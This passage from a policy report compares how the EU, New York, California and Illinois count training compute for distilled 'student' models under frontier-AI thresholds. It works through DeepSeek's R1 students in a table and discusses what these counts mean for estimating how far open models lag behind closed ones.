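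The Commission argues that a modification this large can be expected to change a model significantly. The R1 students show that a much smaller modification can do the same if the training text comes from a strong teacher. DLA Piper makes a similar objection, reporting that institutions have quickly improved open models with modest datasets and far less than a third of the original compute. The Commission concedes that few modifications currently meet its test, which it calls primarily forward-looking.

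### New York's distillation clause

Of the three states, only New York's legislature passed a rule specifically for student models. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), known as the RAISE Act, defined a "frontier model" as either a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a compute cost above $100 million, or a model made from such a model by "knowledge distillation" if its own compute cost exceeded $5 million.

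An earlier version of the bill from the New York State Senate had no $5 million floor, so even a tiny student model made on a few rented chips would have counted as a frontier model if its teacher was one.

The clause passed the teacher's legal status on to the student rather than adding the teacher's compute to the student's, much like Pistillo and Villalobos's proposal to regulate any student whose teacher was over the threshold. The student's developer would have had to know whether the teacher exceeded 10²⁶, which closed companies rarely disclose. Epoch AI's speculative estimates put Grok 4 above that threshold and GPT-5 below it, so a student of Grok 4 could have been a frontier model even if an equally good student of GPT-5 could not.

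The $5 million floor is also hard to translate into FLOP. That sum buys about 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP at the rough price used earlier, $7 million for 10²⁵ FLOP, but about 3 × 10²⁴ at DeepSeek's assumed $2 per GPU hour and V3's speed. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, at an estimated 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, would be below the floor at the first price and above it at the second.

Duties fell only on "large developers", which had trained at least one frontier model and spent more than $100 million on compute for such models. A small company that distilled one model for $6 million had no obligations, even if that model counted as a frontier model. In practice the clause would mostly have applied to the smaller models of companies that already trained very large ones.

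The definition of distillation did not cover all the ways developers use teachers. It covered "supervised learning", in which a model learns from examples of the desired output, and only when a larger model taught a smaller one with similar or equivalent abilities. It would be a stretch to apply the definition to reinforcement learning in which a closed model only grades the student's answers. The requirement of similar abilities might also have excluded students that were much weaker than their teachers.

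Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 but had already agreed on changes with the legislature. In her memorandum, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that the bill imposed broad duties on large models "without adequate specificity". She signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

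The amendment repealed and replaced the whole article (New York State Senate, 2026). The new definition of a frontier model has no compute-cost test. It also has no distillation clause, which removes one of the differences from California's law. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes the amended law as closer to California's, with enforcement from January 2027.

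### The shared definition in three states

California's definition is now the common one. The enacted text of SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations. This total must include the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". New York's amended act uses the same wording.

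The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) does the same. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, the same day as New York's amended act, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

None of the three definitions mentions synthetic data, distillation or teachers. The most natural reading is that legislators meant work on the model's own weights, which is close to the own-run count. But the list of items to include isn't explicitly complete, so one could argue that a teacher's compute was "used" to train its student.

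The definition of a frontier model doesn't specify who must have done the original training run, so the base model's compute appears to count even when a student is built on downloaded weights. In California and New York, however, whether a company is a frontier developer depends on whether it has used, or intends to use, enough compute to pass the threshold. A company that downloaded an open model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP and lightly fine-tuned it could therefore have a frontier model without being a frontier developer.

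Illinois words its definition of a developer slightly differently. The Illinois General Assembly considered an amendment that would have excused the original developer of a modified version and covered an unaffiliated modifier that itself met the definition, but the final definition doesn't include that language.

SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed, included a separate test for modified models. According to a California State Assembly analysis, the bill would have covered a model made by fine-tuning an already covered model using at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations. Like the EU's one-third test, this measured the compute the modifier added, so a student could learn a great deal from a few billion tokens without coming near the limit.

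### One student under every rule

A rule might count four parts of the compute behind DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter Qwen student. Pretraining its base model took about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, training R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴, generating the training data took at most 6 × 10²¹, and fine-tuning took about 2 × 10²¹. The last column compares each total with o1, using the same assumptions as before.

| Rule | Qwen base | R1's training | Writing the data | Fine-tuning | Total (FLOP) | Months behind o1 |
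|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casper and colleagues | no | yes | yes | yes | at least 4.0 × 10²⁴ | at most 17 |
| Erben and colleagues | yes | no | no | yes | 3.5 × 10²⁴ | 18 |
| Frontier Model Forum | yes | no | no | yes | 3.5 × 10²⁴ | 18 |
| Heim and Koessler | yes | no | no | no | 3.5 × 10²⁴ | 18 |
| Epoch AI's database | yes | no | no | no | 3.5 × 10²⁴ | 18 |
| Pistillo and Villalobos, tenfold adjustment | yes | no | no | yes | equivalent to 3.5 × 10²⁵ | 1 |
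| EU guidelines | yes | no | yes, if private | yes | 3.5 × 10²⁴ | 18 |
| California, Illinois and amended New York | yes | no | no | yes | 3.5 × 10²⁴ | 18 |

Pistillo and Villalobos propose lowering the threshold tenfold. The table instead multiplies the student's compute by ten, which has the same legal effect. The table omits New York's 2025 clause because that clause produced no total for a student. The clause wouldn't have covered this student, since R1 was trained with far less than 10²⁶ FLOP and the fine-tuning would have cost a few thousand dollars.

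The EU guidelines and Casper and colleagues' rule give similar totals, although the EU counts the Qwen base model and leaves out R1, while Casper and colleagues count R1 and leave out the base model. Casper and colleagues' total is a minimum because it omits experiments and abandoned runs, which their rule would also count.

The totals agree only because R1 and this base happened to take about the same compute. For the 1.5-billion-parameter student, Casper and colleagues' total is about 24 times the EU total of 1.7 × 10²³ FLOP. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama student, the EU total is larger, at 6.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP against 4 × 10²⁴.

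### Using legal counts in a lag estimate

The figures for closed models are the weakest numbers in a compute-based lag, and regulators could help improve them. A provider whose model will pass 10²⁵ FLOP has to notify the Commission, normally before training ends, and report its estimate to two significant figures with a description of the method. A 30% error in that estimate equals about two months of growth in frontier training compute. The speculative estimates for GPT-5 and o1 could easily be off by more. But analysts may not see the notifications, because the Commission has committed to protecting trade secrets.

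If the figures became public, they would be roughly comparable with existing estimates. The laws all count the base and later training, and Epoch AI's database nearly does the same. The main difference is that the EU also counts private synthetic data, which adds less than two months even for phi-4. An analyst would also have to check the date of each figure, because the Commission treats later development by the same provider as part of one model, so the total can keep growing after release.

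Legal definitions are less useful for deciding how much of an open model's ability came from its teacher, and California's law shows why legislators may be slow to change that. The state's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the law's definition every year, starting by 1 January 2027. It has to consider whether developers can work out their status before training, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. A test that counts teacher compute does badly on all three when the teacher belongs to another company.

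An error in a compute total can also leave a regulator's threshold decision unchanged but badly distort a lag estimate. For the smallest R1 student, the EU's total and Casper and colleagues' total are both below the 10²⁵ threshold. Either total would lead a regulator to the same decision, but an analyst would get lag estimates about 24 months apart.
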